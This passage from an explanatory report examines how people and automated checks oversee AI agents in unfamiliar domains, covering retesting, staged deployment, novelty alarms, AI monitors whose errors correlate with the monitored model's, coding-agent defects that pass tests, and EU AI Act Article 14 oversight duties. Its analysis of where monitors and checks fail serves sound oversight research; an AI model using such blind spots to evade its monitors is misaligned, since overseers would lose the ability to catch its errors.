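This requirement is hardest to meet in new domains. An agent with new permissions might do something harmful that no evaluator has thought to look for. The belief model would also have to be right about what people think is happening in an unfamiliar setting, where their assumptions may differ from those they make about routine work. Measurements of human projection could help build such a model, but no experiment has tested the proposal yet.

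### Remedies and what they cost

The most direct remedy is to test the agent again in each new domain. A few trials are usually enough to reveal a high failure rate. If the agent fails 25% of security reviews, a developer who runs ten trials has a 94% chance of seeing at least one failure. Showing that the agent is as reliable at reviews as at routine work takes many more trials. To be 95% confident that it fails less than 2% of the time, the developer would need 149 trials without a failure.

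These figures assume that she recognizes every failure. If she catches only 40% of them, ten trials of the bad agent have about a 35% chance of looking perfect to her. She can avoid this by using code with known flaws, so she doesn't have to judge the results from scratch. But someone has to prepare the code, and the trials will only cover flaws that people already know about.

Organizations can also test the people along with the system. *READY or Not* (2026) recommends evaluating an agent together with its human oversight, and reporting how reliable the combination is, how much work it demands from people and what it costs to run. AI Frontiers' *How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings* describes tests of how people perform when the AI does well, moderately or badly. It reports that nurses in those tests did not reliably recognize when the AI's predictions were right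 or wrong, which a hospital could not have discovered by testing only with good predictions.

Staged deployment limits the harm an agent can do while people learn how it behaves. The developer might first let the agent only read code, then let it change a copy, and finally let it change the live system. At each stage, she would check everything until she had enough results to justify checking less. In the invented example, checking all 100 novel tasks uses the whole review budget, so someone has to pay for more reviewers, accept delays or leave the routine work unchecked. Each new permission also creates a new setting, so the agent can still behave unexpectedly at the last stage.

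A novelty alarm would flag tasks that differ from those the system has handled before. Suppose an alarm flags 80% of the novel tasks in the example and 10% of the routine ones, or 170 tasks in total. Reviewers don't have time to check them all, but if they check 100 at random, they will come across about 13 errors and catch five of them, three times as many as they would catch without the alarm. So even a fairly crude alarm could be very useful, as long as it responds to differences that matter. An alarm that compares a task's demands with the model's abilities, as ADeLe does, might work better than one that looks for unusual wording.

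No published study seems to have tested whether such alarms improve people's oversight of language models or agents. The nearest evidence is the experiment in which people who were warned about an odd apartment followed the model's inflated price less closely. But those warnings were always right, and a reviewer who gets 90 false alarms for every 80 real ones may start to ignore them all.

Pilots routinely practice handling rare failures, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) recommends that training for overseers include cases where the AI is known to be wrong. It also recommends that overseers' careers not suffer when they override the system, since people under pressure to process cases quickly have a reason not to override it. Practice takes time away from other work, and overseers would probably have to repeat it, because drivers tended to forget limits they never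 encountered. Practice can also teach too much caution, as it did for the people with basic French who practiced with a speech translator.

Finally, developers could notify users when a system's behavior changes. A useful notice would name the kinds of task the system has got worse at, but developers may not know how an update affects a particular user's work. Users can find some of these changes themselves by running the new version on old tasks that the previous one got right, which takes little effort if they have automatic tests. This won't reveal changes on tasks they have never tried. There also seems to be no research on such notices, so it is unclear how much users would learn from them.

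### Whether checks and monitors can replace prediction

People predict AI behavior so poorly that it may be better not to rely on their predictions at all. Automatic tests can check the patches, and another AI model can read every action an agent takes and block suspicious ones. This monitor doesn't get tired, and it can review all 1,000 tasks instead of 100.

The invented example supports this argument. Suppose a monitor catches 40% of the errors on routine tasks but only 20% on novel ones, because it also does worse on unfamiliar work. It will catch about 12 errors, more than the 10 that people catch by checking every novel task. (This ignores the time people would spend on its false alarms.)

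But tests only catch the kinds of failure someone thought to test for. In their main experiment, Dissanayake and colleagues gave 36 people programming tasks with a coding agent. The agent's code was correct, had a defect that made the final checks fail, or had a defect that passed those checks. Participants readily noticed the failed checks but often missed the defects that passed, while remaining highly confident. Some ran only generic checks, and others produced evidence of the defect but misread it. Outcome checks work well when they cover the failures that matter. To know whether they do in a new domain, someone has to predict how the system might fail there.

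Checking outcomes also comes too late for some actions, such as sending an email or deleting the only copy of a file. A monitor can step in earlier, but it is an AI system too, and someone has to judge how well it will work in the new domain. It may also miss the same problems as the model it monitors. In Shi and colleagues' study, the Sonnet and Gemini models' errors correlated at 0.60, compared with about 0.41 between a model's errors and people's.

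This is a reason to use monitors and people together. In the example, a monitor covering all the tasks and people checking the novel ones would together catch about 20 errors if they catch errors on novel tasks independently. If, on novel tasks, the monitor catches only errors that people also catch, the total is about 17. Either way, they catch more than either would alone, but people still have to know which tasks are novel.

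Automating that choice has proved difficult. Shi and colleagues tested many rules for deciding whether to use the person's answer or the model's, mostly based on how confident each was. Across 260 combinations of questions, confidence measures and kinds of help, even the best rule for each combination averaged 0.3 points worse than always using whichever of the two was better overall. The potential gain was large, but these rules failed to identify the cases where the person was right and the model was wrong.

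### What the EU AI Act asks of overseers

The European Union's AI Act requires human oversight of systems it classes as high-risk, such as those used in hiring, education or credit assessment. According to the European Commission's *Article 14* page, providers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to "properly understand the relevant capacities and limitations" of the system, as far as is appropriate and proportionate. They must also be able to watch for unexpected performance, interpret the output, override it and stop the system. For remote biometric identification, two competent people must normally confirm a match separately before anyone acts on it.

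Much of what Article 14 requires depends on prediction. Overseers who understand a system's limitations know roughly where it will fail, and they can recognize unexpected performance only if their expectations are reasonably accurate. But the article doesn't specify a test of whether overseers can predict the system, and a provider might try to comply by writing a good manual. The article also covers only risks from a system's intended purpose and from reasonably foreseeable misuse, which leaves out uses that nobody anticipated.

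The article also requires that overseers be able to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (Laux and Ruschemeier, 2025) argues that the Act focuses on providers and doesn't adequately address design and context as causes of this bias. The evidence on reviewers gives this concern some support. An employer that shows the AI's answer first and rewards speed may encourage overreliance even among people who know about the risk.

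None of these duties apply yet. They were due to start on August 2, 2026 for uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include the three above, but an amendment that took effect on July 27 postponed them, according to the National Law Review. Under that amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they will apply to those uses from December 2, 2027, and to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices from August 2, 2028. The EU's main stated reasons were delays in preparing technical standards and national enforcement arrangements.

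A high-risk system already on the market before the relevant date generally comes under the rules only if its design later changes significantly. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, whether or not their design changes. Using an unchanged system on new kinds of cases doesn't seem to count as a design change, although it can make people's predictions about it just as unreliable as an update would.
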